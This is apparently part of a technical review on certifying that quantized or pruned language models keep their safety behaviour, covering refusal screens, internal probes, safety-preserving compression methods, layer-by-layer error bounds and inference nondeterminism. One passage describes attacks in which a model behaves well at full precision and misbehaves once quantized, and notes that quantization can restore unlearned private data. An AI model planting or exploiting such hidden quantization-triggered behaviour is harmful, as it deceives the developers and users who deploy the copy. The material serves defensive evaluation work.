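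Kadadekar found a more limited use for refusal openings. Copies that refused less also tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings when they did refuse. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score and sent every copy above a cutoff for full safety testing. The score caught all ten dangerous copies and classed 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low-risk. But Kadadekar chose the features and cutoff using the same 45 copies. Refitting the feature weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but this doesn't test whether the features or cutoff would work on new models. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating the score for each new setting and does not treat a low score as a certificate.

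### Internal probes as substitutes for behavioral tests

A test of the model's internal state could be faster than generating and judging replies, and might reveal damage before any reply shows it. Kadadekar tried four such probes on 17 original, AWQ and GPTQ models:

- The change in how uncertain the model is about its first token didn't separate dangerous copies from others.
- The direction in the activations that carries refusal barely moved, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.
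- Changes in the model's confidence were no better at identifying dangerous copies.
- Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This was true of safe and dangerous copies alike, so it didn't identify the dangerous ones.

With only 17 models, a moderately useful probe could have gone unnoticed. But Kaya's results support the same conclusion. In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding increased compliance and moved the activations away from refusal, as expected. But the activations of several other altered copies moved nearly as far without an increase in compliance. Across the original and 15 altered versions, this movement did not correlate significantly with compliance. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak correlation, but the version with twice the real rounding error had the largest change in behavior, and its activations moved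 in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Prosvirnin and colleagues built a more elaborate probe. At the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, their method estimates which words each layer makes available for the reply. It counts how many of the top 100 belong to a fixed list of words about danger and refusal. The score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt has a higher count than a random harmless prompt that sounds alarming. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and most of the unaltered models scored about 0.97.

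At 4 bits, this score fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B. It barely changed in the 4-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models, but a combined measure that also counts words associated with complying worsened. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that increased compliance is the main weakness of quantized models. Their behavioral results don't show this, since none of the three models gave more harmful replies at 4 bits and all three refused slightly more often. The probe may have detected damage that stronger attacks would expose, but the study doesn't test that. Prosvirnin and colleagues say that passing their screen is "not a safety certification" and only qualifies a copy for behavioral testing.

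### Compressing a model to preserve its alignment

If a developer can name the behavior to keep, the compression method can aim for it. Al Hakim and colleagues look for the weights that matter most for safety. They measure how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's loss, or prediction error, on AdvBench, and subtract a multiple of the same measure on ordinary instructions:

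safety score = sensitivity on AdvBench − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions.

They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, and round the rest to 4. They report that this reduces the damage to both safety and fairness without retraining.

The approach assumes that a fairly small set of weights carries the behavior. Elluru and colleagues' results from their image model give reason to doubt this. They identified the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal and pruned half of the weights in them. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% after the same pruning of random components. This suggests that safety may be too widely spread to protect by preserving only a small share of the weights, but it doesn't refute the method, because whole components are much coarser than individual weights.

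CAQ, the method in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changes the goal of the compression instead. It compares the copy q with two models: the safety-trained original p and the base model b from before that training. It adjusts how the weights are transformed before rounding so as to minimize

KL(p ‖ q) − α × KL(b ‖ q).

The first term pulls the copy toward the original, and the second pushes the copy away from the base model. CAQ computes the first over the 500 tokens most probable under the original and the second over the 500 tokens on which p and b differ most.

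This formula favors a copy that refuses more often than the original. Suppose the only possible responses are "Sorry" and "Sure", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under p and 0.2 and 0.8 under b. With α at 0.75, as in the experiments, a copy identical to the original scores about −1.02. A copy that gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01 scores about −2.25, which is better because the method minimizes the score. A developer who uses CAQ would therefore need the limit on over-refusal.

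The experiments rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and measured safety with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test:

| Model | Original | OSTQuant, the best earlier method | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, CAQ recovered about half of the lost points. A version that minimized ordinary KL divergence scored 58.0, with slightly better perplexity than CAQ, so the method that best predicted text did not best preserve safety. The gains on the other two models, 0.3 and 0.8 points, could be chance, because the Llama-3.1-8B score moved up and down by more than a point as the number of tokens in the second term changed. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognizes unsafe content, so a good score doesn't show that the model refuses unsafe requests.

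*Q-realign* (2026) keeps the activations for harmless prompts close to their original values and pushes those for harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of a boundary learned by a probe. Probes have been poor predictors of behavior, so a copy made this way still needs a behavioral test. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs safety after quantization, but the CAQ paper criticizes it for needing specially prepared data.

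Each of these methods could help a copy meet a refusal specification, but none replaces the test. If AdvBench requests guided the compression, the test should use other requests. Otherwise, it may show only that the copy still refuses the AdvBench requests.

### Behaviors nobody thought to name

A list of named properties can omit something important. The CAQ paper cites a finding by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) that quantization could restore up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had made a model unlearn. Rounding could explain this, because if unlearning moves a weight from 0.237 to 0.22 and the quantization grid has steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.2 and the change disappears. A compressed copy could therefore meet every limit on refusals and honesty while revealing private details that the original had unlearned.

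Some changes would be even harder to anticipate. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studies how quantization affects a preference for pandas that models acquired through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. A developer would have no reason to list this preference. It is harmless, but a model could acquire a worse trait in the same way.

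Supporters of preserving only named properties reply that the developer tested the original model only for certain behaviors, so a certificate for the compressed copy needs to show only that those results still hold. For example, if nobody tested the original for leaking private details, there is no result to preserve.

This reply is good for a newly released model but weaker for one that people have used for a year. Millions of conversations may have provided evidence that the original rarely does anything alarming, including things nobody would have put on a list. That evidence doesn't apply to a copy that satisfies only the named limits.

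The developer can partly make up for this by also comparing the copy with the original on a wide range of text and investigating where they differ most. The named limits still decide whether the copy passes. This comparison may miss small changes, as Kaya's half-strength rounding error shows.

Deliberate attacks are harder to catch. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2024) showing that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. The attacker can choose a hidden behavior that testers are unlikely to have listed. A developer who trained the original model can be fairly confident that it has no such behavior, but someone who downloaded it from a stranger can't.

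## The case for proofs from the weights

Anyone who has the original and compressed weights can subtract one from the other and see exactly what compression changed. Engineers seldom know a disturbance this precisely. The changes are rounding errors, and the model processes them only through arithmetic. People who want proofs from the weights therefore argue that a developer should use this knowledge to derive a single limit on how far the output can move for any prompt.

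A tight limit of this kind would cover what tests miss, including jailbreaks that haven't been invented yet and behaviors that nobody listed for testing. A model built to misbehave only after quantization would fail to meet the limit, because the attack requires the copy's output to be very different from the original's. The limit would also supply the likelihood-ratio bound that quantization and pruning otherwise lack.

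### From logits to probabilities

A language model's last layer gives each token t a score z_t, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_s), where s runs over the vocabulary.

Suppose a proof shows that compression moves no logit by more than h. The numerator then changes by a factor of at most e^h, and so does the sum below it, which gives

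e^(−2h) ≤ q(t)/p(t) ≤ e^(2h).

With h = 0.1, the largest possible ratio is e^0.2, or about 1.22, so a token's probability can rise from one in a million to at most 1.22 in a million.

The same assumption limits the KL divergence. If d_t is the change in the logit of token t, then q(t) is proportional to p(t) × e^(d_t), and

KL(p ‖ q) = ln Σ p(t) e^(d_t) − Σ p(t) d_t.

By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, this is at most one eighth of the squared width of d_t's range. The range runs from −h to h, so the limit is (2h)²/8 = h²/2. For h = 0.1, that is 0.005 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality total variation is then at most 0.05. The same argument holds with p and q swapped, so reverse KL has the same limit.

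Compression cannot change the token that greedy decoding picks if the top logit leads the next one by more than 2h. At h = 0.1, this covers any top token that is more than 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up, such as 0.56 against 0.44. Sampling at a temperature below 1 weakens the guarantee because it divides the logits by the temperature. At 0.7, an h of 0.1 becomes 0.14, and the largest factor by which a token's probability can change rises from 1.22 to 1.33. These limits apply to a single token, and the factors multiply over a response.

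Real copies can come close to h = 0.1 on ordinary text. Helcig and colleagues made a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 5.59 bits per weight with an average KL of 0.004 nats. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the logit changes, so the logits that matter typically moved by about √0.008, or 0.09. A proof would have to show that the changes stay about that small after every prefix.

### Following an error through the layers

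In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let W be a layer's original weights and x its original input, and let Ŵ and x̂ be the same things in the compressed network. Before the activation function, the two networks differ by

Ŵx̂ − Wx = (Ŵ − W)x + Ŵ(x̂ − x).

The first term is the error that compressing this layer adds. The second is the error that arrives from earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's weights.

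The norm of a vector is its length, and the norm of a matrix is the most by which it can lengthen any vector. So the error added at a layer is at most ‖Ŵ − W‖ × ‖x‖. Later layers can magnify it, but by no more than their Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. For a layer with ReLU, the norm of the weight matrix will do, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Adding up the contributions of all n layers gives

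change in the output ≤ Σ_k ‖Ŵ_k − W_k‖ × ‖x_k‖ × L_(k+1) × … × L_n,

where x_k is the input to layer k and L_j is the Lipschitz constant of compressed layer j. If the weight change at one layer has norm 0.02 and the input has length 10, that layer adds an error of at most 0.2. If two more layers follow, with constants of 2 and 3, the error at the output is at most 1.2. No single logit can move further than this total, so it can serve as h.

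The argument is correct for every input whose length the developer can bound, and computing the norms takes little time. But the bound multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so it can grow quickly with depth. If every layer has a constant of 1.5, an error that passes through 32 layers can grow by a factor of 1.5³², or about 430,000. If each layer also adds an error of 0.001, the bound on the total error is about 860. This value of h is useless, because even h = 5 would allow a token to become 22,000 times as likely.

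Using more bits doesn't fix the bound. Each extra bit per weight roughly halves the rounding error, so canceling a factor of 430,000 takes about 19 extra bits per weight, while the original model uses only 16 in total.

Errors in real networks probably grow far less than this, because the worst case requires the error to point in the most magnified direction at every layer. Suppose that each layer stretches one direction in 100 by a factor of 1.5 and shrinks the other 99 to 0.9 of their length. An error spread evenly over the directions then shrinks to about 0.91 of its size in one layer. If every layer also mixes the directions thoroughly, only about 5% of the error is left after 32 layers. The guaranteed limit, which assumes growth by 1.5 at every layer, is millions of times larger than this actual error. But a proof can't assume that the mixing happens on every prompt.

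The formula also covers pruning, since deleting a weight changes it by a known amount. Pruning usually changes the weights more than rounding does. If a layer's weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1, 4-bit rounding produces errors about 6% as large as the weights, measured by the root of the summed squares. Deleting the half of the weights closest to zero produces a change of about 35% by the same measure.

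### Attention, residual connections and normalization

Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, have parts that complicate this argument. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives separate error limits for feed-forward layers, attention, residual connections and layer normalization. A developer can therefore already bound the error in each part, but combining these bounds is harder.

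A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + f(x). If f has a Lipschitz constant of L, the whole block has one of at most 1 + L. This bound is never below 1, so it cannot show that errors shrink, however small L is. A 32-layer transformer has 64 such blocks, because each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Even if every f has a constant of only 0.1, the bound for all 64 blocks together is 1.1⁶⁴, or about 446. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that without residual connections, the constant shrinks rapidly with depth, but the model loses much of its ability to represent different inputs differently.

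Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size before a block processes it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root of its mean square. This halves any error in a vector whose entries have a typical size of 2, but multiplies the error by about 100 if the typical size is 0.01. A small constant under the root prevents division by zero. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, the factor can reach 1,000 for vectors near zero, and a proof has to use that figure unless it also shows that no prompt produces such a vector.

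Attention is the hardest part. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens so far by dot product. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights for averaging the tokens' value vectors. Suppose all the vectors are single numbers, the query is u, and there are two earlier tokens, one whose key and value are both R and one whose key and value are both −R. Ignoring the current token's own key and value, the scores are uR and −uR, and the output is R × tanh(uR). Near u = 0, the output changes R² times as fast as u does. With R = 10, moving u from 0 to 0.001 moves the output by about 0.1, which is 100 times as far. Because R can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

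Limiting the size of the inputs solves this, and normalization does limit it. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a bound for one head:

L ≤ ‖W_V‖ × (1 + κ × 2 ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ r² / √d).

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are the weight matrices that produce queries, keys and values, r is the length of the longest token vector, d is the number of entries in a query, and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how sensitive the softmax is. The bound doesn't depend on the prompt's length, but it grows with the square of r.

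Ignoring the learned rescaling that usually follows RMSNorm, a normalized vector of 4,096 entries has a length of at most 64. If d is 128 and all three matrices have norm 1, the formula gives a constant of about 725. When a head puts 99% of its weight on one token, κ drops to 0.04 and the constant drops to about 30. Heads in trained models often concentrate their weight like this, but a proof for every prompt has to allow for a prompt on which a head splits its weight evenly.

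### Following two networks at once

The norms treat every weight change of a given size as equally bad. Differential verification, a family of methods, keeps more of the detail by computing the range of possible differences between the two networks at each neuron.

An example with one weight shows the advantage of bounding the difference between two networks directly over checking each network separately. Suppose the original computes x and the compressed copy computes 0.98x, for any x from −10 to 10. Their outputs range from −10 to 10 and from −9.8 to 9.8, so checking them separately shows only that they differ by at most 19.8. The difference is actually 0.02x, which is at most 0.2 in absolute value.

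ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, two programs that Paulsen and colleagues published in 2020, apply this idea layer by layer, using the same split into new and inherited error as above. The difficult step is ReLU. If a neuron's value is positive in both networks, the difference stays the same, and if it is negative in both, the difference becomes zero. If compression might change the sign, or the sign depends on the input, the program has to allow for several cases. Li and colleagues explain that ReluDiff uses a fixed numerical range in these cases, while NeuroDiff bounds the possible differences more precisely with straight lines above and below them.

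These programs work best when compression changes the weights only slightly. Teuber and colleagues (2021) recommend them for cases such as cutting 32-bit weights to 16 bits, but found that performance suffers when the weights differ more. Their own method, which can handle two networks with different structures, pushes whole sets of inputs through both networks and splits a set in two wherever a neuron could be on or off. The first, exact version took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) for nine test cases on small networks.

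Matos and colleagues use verification to guide the compression. A search program proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier looks for an input near one of the test examples on which the copy's top answer changes. If it finds one, the search restarts with that input added to the cases the copy must get right. The process ends when the verifier finds no more of these inputs, or when even the highest allowed precision fails.

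Exact checking is slow because the problem itself is hard. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Proving equivalence means showing that no input makes the two networks' outputs differ by ε or more. A single such input disproves equivalence, and anyone can confirm it by running both networks. But deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and no known method for solving NP-complete problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

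Teuber and colleagues start their proof from the problem of deciding whether a network can produce an output that meets certain linear conditions, which other researchers had already shown to be NP-complete. They pair this network with a copy that has extra neurons encoding the conditions, so that the two differ by ε on some input exactly when the original can meet the conditions. A fast equivalence checker could therefore be used to solve the older problem quickly too.

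This result concerns arbitrary pairs of networks, but a lightly rounded copy may be easier to check than most. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off, but nearly all of them may be impossible, and in practice the number of cases is usually far below the maximum. The theorem also doesn't rule out computing a loose limit quickly, as the product of norms does, but a method that is fast, exact and general seems out of reach.

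### Certifying a share of the inputs

Li and colleagues' program SimCert avoids part of this difficulty by certifying only a share of the inputs. It bounds the difference between the networks in the same way as NeuroDiff, with two linear functions of the input, one always above the true difference and one always below it. It then treats the inputs as independent random numbers within stated ranges and calculates how often both functions stay within the tolerance.

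For the calculation, SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality. For a quantity Z with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean,

P(Z exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier program, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of Z but not its variance. The difference between a network and a lightly compressed copy usually has a small variance, so Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, tends to give a tighter bound.

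Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input variable x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a difference that lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5 for at least 13.9% of the values of x, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. With only one variable, the guaranteed share can also be computed directly from the two lines. The upper line never reaches 0.5, and the lower line is above −0.5 whenever x is greater than −0.56, which is 78% of the range. Bernstein's inequality therefore certifies less than a third of the share that the two lines guarantee.

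SimCert also handles pruned networks, which ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can't handle because they need the two networks to have matching neurons. SimCert puts each deleted neuron back with its output fixed at zero, so the difference at that position is the original neuron's output.

The networks in these studies are small:

| Task | Network | Study |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | Matos and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
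| MNIST, handwritten digits | 784 inputs, 20 or 35 neurons | Matos and colleagues |
| MNIST | 784 inputs, 3 or 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | Li and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, small color pictures | 3,072 inputs, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | Li and colleagues |

The CIFAR-10 network has roughly 20 million weights, about 1/400 as many as an 8-billion-weight language model. Its certificates are also local, applying only to variations of a given picture in which 30 chosen pixels may change. A 1,000-token prompt enters a language model of that size as about four million numbers, and a safety claim has to cover prompts that have nothing in common.

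With 5% of the CIFAR-10 network pruned, NeuroDiff could guarantee a tolerance of 0.075 if each of the 30 pixels changed by at most 0.310, on a scale from 0 to 1. SimCert raised the pixel limit to 0.372 by allowing exceptions for one input in 10,000. Depth had a larger effect. On MNIST, with the same allowance for exceptions, the permitted change fell from 0.032 with three layers to 0.017 with four. Li and colleagues plan to extend the method to transformers.

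For refusals, the exceptions would be a more serious problem than the network size. A guarantee that holds for 99.99% of pictures is reasonable for a camera if its pictures vary at random, but people who write jailbreaks would deliberately look for prompts in the remaining 0.01%.

### Bounds for models of useful size

Research on large models has mostly produced guarantees for one layer at a time. *OptRot* (2025) proves a worst-case limit on a layer's error when each weight is rounded to the nearest grid value. GPTQ's error is harder to bound because the method adjusts weights it has not yet rounded and can push one far beyond the end of the grid. Cutting that weight back to the grid may cause a large error. *OptRot* therefore gives a limit that holds with high probability for a modified GPTQ that rounds at random.

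The first error bounds for GPTQ itself come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*. Let X be the layer's inputs on the sample of text that GPTQ uses, w one column of N weights, ŵ the rounded version, and s the grid step. Rounding each weight to the nearest value guarantees that

‖Xw − Xŵ‖ ≤ ½ s √N × ‖X‖.

GPTQ replaces ‖X‖ with a smaller quantity, √(‖X‖_F²/N + λ), where ‖X‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of X and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. In the extreme case where all N inputs to the layer are identical, the limit falls by a factor of about √N, or 64 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. In that case, GPTQ can use each weight to cancel the rounding error of the one before.

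This guarantee holds for any weights, but it applies only to the sample and assumes an infinite grid. For other inputs, the error depends on how far the weights have moved, and GPTQ's guarantee on that distance is weaker than that of rounding to the nearest value. Rounding to the nearest value moves the column by at most ½ s √N. With the usual setting of λ, Zhang and colleagues' limit for GPTQ is about ten times that. GPTQ may therefore be a worse starting point for a proof about every prompt, even though it does better on the sample.

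Zhang and colleagues also show that the expected error on a new input depends on how well the sample represents the inputs the model will receive. *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization* (2026) bounds this expected error for GPTQ, which it calls OPTQ, and warns that the method can fit accidental correlations in a small sample. But we can infer little about jailbreaks from an average error on ordinary text.

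An acceptable total error can also hide a large error in one entry, and one wrong logit can change the top token. Zhang and colleagues construct cases in which GPTQ's largest single error grows in proportion to √N. They reduce this growth to √(ln N) with stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.37 up to 3 with probability 0.37 and down to 2 otherwise, so the errors average zero. For N = 4,096, √N is 64 and √(ln N) is about 2.9. The reduction holds with high probability over the random choices made when the file is produced.

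Studies of low-precision arithmetic show the same contrast between worst and typical cases. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), which experiments on a small GPT-2 model, compares limits for a sum of n products. The worst-case limit grows with n × u, where u is the relative spacing of the number format, and the probabilistic one with √n × u. In BF16, u is 2⁻⁷, so for n = 4,096 these come to 32 and 0.5. A relative error of up to 32 is no information at all. (Most hardware adds up such sums at higher precision, which makes both figures much smaller.)

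Some results cover whole networks. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) tracks a worst-case relative error for each entry through the layers of a general network, which preserves more detail than a single norm. Budzinskiy and colleagues give a worst-case bound for a complete transformer, but it treats quantization as rounding, without modeling any particular scheme, and leaves out the KV cache. Under this bound, stability depends on the size of the weights and on how quickly the token vectors grow from block to block. Experiments with GPT-2 supported part of that analysis. They acknowledge that worst-case bounds are conservative. *LAMP* (2026) notes that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, and focuses instead on the error at each step, which is easier to control.

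| Bound | Kind | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| *OptRot*, plain rounding | Worst case | One layer |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPTQ | Worst case on the sample text | One layer |
| *Generalization behavior of OPTQ*, GPTQ | Average over new inputs | One layer |
| Helcig and colleagues, choice of grid | Average | One layer |
| Budzinskiy and colleagues, rounding | Worst case | Whole transformer |
| Li and colleagues, pruning and quantization | Stated share of inputs | Whole network, small |

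None of these gives a language model a guaranteed h close to the roughly 0.09 typically measured in Helcig and colleagues' copy. Extending the one-layer results to the output still requires the product of Lipschitz constants. Under the earlier assumptions of a 0.001 error per layer and a factor of 1.5, the guaranteed limit is nearly 10,000 times the measured change.

Critics take a gap of this size as a reason to give up on proofs. Supporters reasonably answer that the measurement comes from ordinary text and that the true worst case is somewhere between the measured and proven numbers. Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from loose proofs and how much from undiscovered prompts on which the two models disagree more. Deliberately searching for such prompts would raise the measured number, and better proofs would lower the proven one.

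Developers could also make the problem easier by training models whose layers have small Lipschitz constants. Budzinskiy and colleagues cite research in which controlling the size of the weights curbs the growth through residual connections, and other work suggesting that such networks may be less capable. This training would have to happen before compression, so it doesn't help with the models that people already run in 4 bits.

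## How much an uncompressed model differs from itself

On real hardware, an uncompressed model often produces slightly different logits from one run to the next on the same prompt, and sometimes a different response, even under greedy decoding. The error bounds for compressed weights mostly leave this variation out and treat the original model as a fixed function that always gives the same probabilities for the same prefix. A certificate can't sensibly require a compressed copy to be closer to the original than two runs of the original are to each other, so anyone setting a tolerance has to know how large this variation is.

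### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) use this format to add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds back down to 1, and so does adding 0.0027 next. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same total in both orders for these numbers, though other sums can still differ in their last digits.

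Every logit depends on many sums of this kind, most over thousands of products. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputed a common explanation for the variation in language models, which is that the cores of a graphics processor work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results, and the operations that generate text rarely depend on which core finishes first.

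An uncompressed model can give different outputs for the same prompt, mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch whose size depends on traffic. Each operation runs as a small program called a kernel, which divides its work to keep all the processor's cores busy. With 200 requests in the batch, each core can compute whole sums for one request. With only two, the kernel may split each sum across many cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding, so another user's request can change the logits for yours.

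LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest source of variation. *Detent* (2026) adds that the server may choose different kernels for different batches, or process a long prompt in one piece or several. Changing the number or type of graphics processors can also cause variation.

### Near-ties and exact ties

Numerical noise alone can change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the response continued from a different word. The gap between the two words' logits, which equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, shrank from 0.125 to almost zero.

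BF16 makes such jumps likely because it rounds logits coarsely. Between 16 and 32, the values it can store are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.03 and 19.97 both become 20. Felicio found that the top two tokens tied exactly in 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps in BF16, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%. The software breaks ties by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. Ties cause most flips when a disturbance is very small, so Felicio recomputed the last layer in FP32 before analyzing the gaps between tokens.

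*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares BF16 with FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision but a smaller range. On the same hardware, repeated runs in one format matched bit for bit. Switching formats changed the text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. For one small model on school math, 59 of 100 outputs differed, and in 30 of those the top-scoring tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step where the outputs diverged.

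### How far the responses diverge

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

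Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, again with greedy decoding. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups. The standard deviation of its response length on a given problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. FP16 reduced these figures to 5.74 points and about 6,000 tokens, and FP32 reduced both to zero. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in BF16.

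Outputs with different text often have the same practical result. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on coding tasks in BF16 and FP16, the two versions wrote identical text on 26.2% of tasks but agreed on whether the code passed its tests on 97.6%. The same model was less stable on school math, where 19% of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Measuring in nats how much the original model differs from itself between runs shows which tolerances are too strict to be meaningful. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in several ways with the same weights. The table compares each run with a full pass over the text in the same number format. It also includes their figures for compressed copies of the model, which they ran in FP16 on other samples of similar text.

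| What changed | Mean KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but token-by-token generation, FP32 | 0.00000000008 |
| Nothing but token-by-token generation, FP16 | 0.000018 |
| Nothing but token-by-token generation, BF16 | 0.0011 |
| Nothing but the attention kernel, BF16 | 0.039 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits with GPTQ | 0.00045 |
| Weights rounded to the nearest 8-bit value | 0.0018 |
| Weights rounded to the nearest 6-bit value | 0.031 |
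| Weights rounded to 4 bits with AWQ | 0.10 |

In BF16, computing outputs token by token instead of in one full pass changed them more than 8-bit GPTQ rounding did in FP16, and switching the attention kernel changed them more than 6-bit rounding did. The uncompressed model in BF16 would therefore fail a tolerance of 0.0005 nats. This model may be an extreme case, since Du and colleagues list it among those whose outputs differed between BF16 and FP16 on every prompt. At 4 bits, however, compression clearly changes the outputs more than these numerical differences do.

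Token-by-token generation in BF16 also changed the top token at 1.9% of positions. Helcig and colleagues' distribution-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B differed from its original at the same rate on varied prompts. The two figures come from different models, so we can't conclude that the copy's changes were only noise. Testing that would require comparing Qwen3-8B with itself on the same prompts.

### What batch-invariant kernels restore

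A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. An ordinary attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four groups of 250 or eight groups of 125, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version uses a fixed group size, for example 256, which gives three groups of 256 and one of 232, so the grouping depends only on the length of the text. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical.

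The first version took 55 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short responses with Qwen3-8B, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. *BlockLock* (2026) still measured more than double the usual latency for the batch-invariant kernels in vLLM. Making one request deterministic can also slow down the others on the same server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026) with 11 requests, doing so cut the total output per second by 56%.

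Fixing the shape of the batch adds less overhead, because ordinary kernels then divide their work the same way every time. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding batches to a standard size. BlockLock, which also fixes the shape, increased latency by 5.4% to 6.9%.

Making a model's output repeatable doesn't make it more accurate, because the model still rounds as much as before, just in the same way each time. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the results may still change with different hardware or software versions, and *Detent* points out that batch-invariant kernels don't control which kernel the server chooses. A 4-bit copy may also need different kernels from its original, so differences between their outputs can come from the arithmetic as well as the rounded weights.

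A developer can largely separate these effects by running both models in FP32. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights at 16 bits and does all the calculations in FP32. Calculating in FP32 isolates the effect of the weights, but users will still receive the deployed format's output, so a certificate should cover that too.

### When the KL calculation itself is wrong

Rounding also affects the measurement of small differences. KL adds positive and negative terms that nearly cancel when two distributions are close. In the earlier example, where probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.59 and 0.41,

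0.60 × ln(0.60/0.59) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.41) ≈ 0.01008 − 0.00988 ≈ 0.0002 nats.

Storing each logarithm in FP16 can introduce an error of up to 0.00024, which is as large as the KL being calculated. The calculated KL can therefore be far too high, zero or negative, although a true KL is never below zero.

Yang and colleagues tested the standard routines in PyTorch, a library widely used to build and run language models. For the 8-bit GPTQ copy, the usual KL function in FP16 understated the mean KL by 19% and returned a negative value for 30.2% of tokens. One of its averaging settings returned exactly zero. Users often replace negative values with zero, which makes two different models look identical. If left negative, a result would pass any upper limit on KL.

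These errors can also change which parts of a model seem most sensitive. Yang and colleagues rounded the model's 28 layers to 8 bits one at a time and ranked them by the resulting KL. The usual FP16 function gave a negative mean KL for 24 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order. Its ranking still identified the right eight layers to protect from rounding. The ranking from another routine, run in BF16, led to four wrong layers being protected, which raised the KL of the resulting mixed-precision model by 9.8%.

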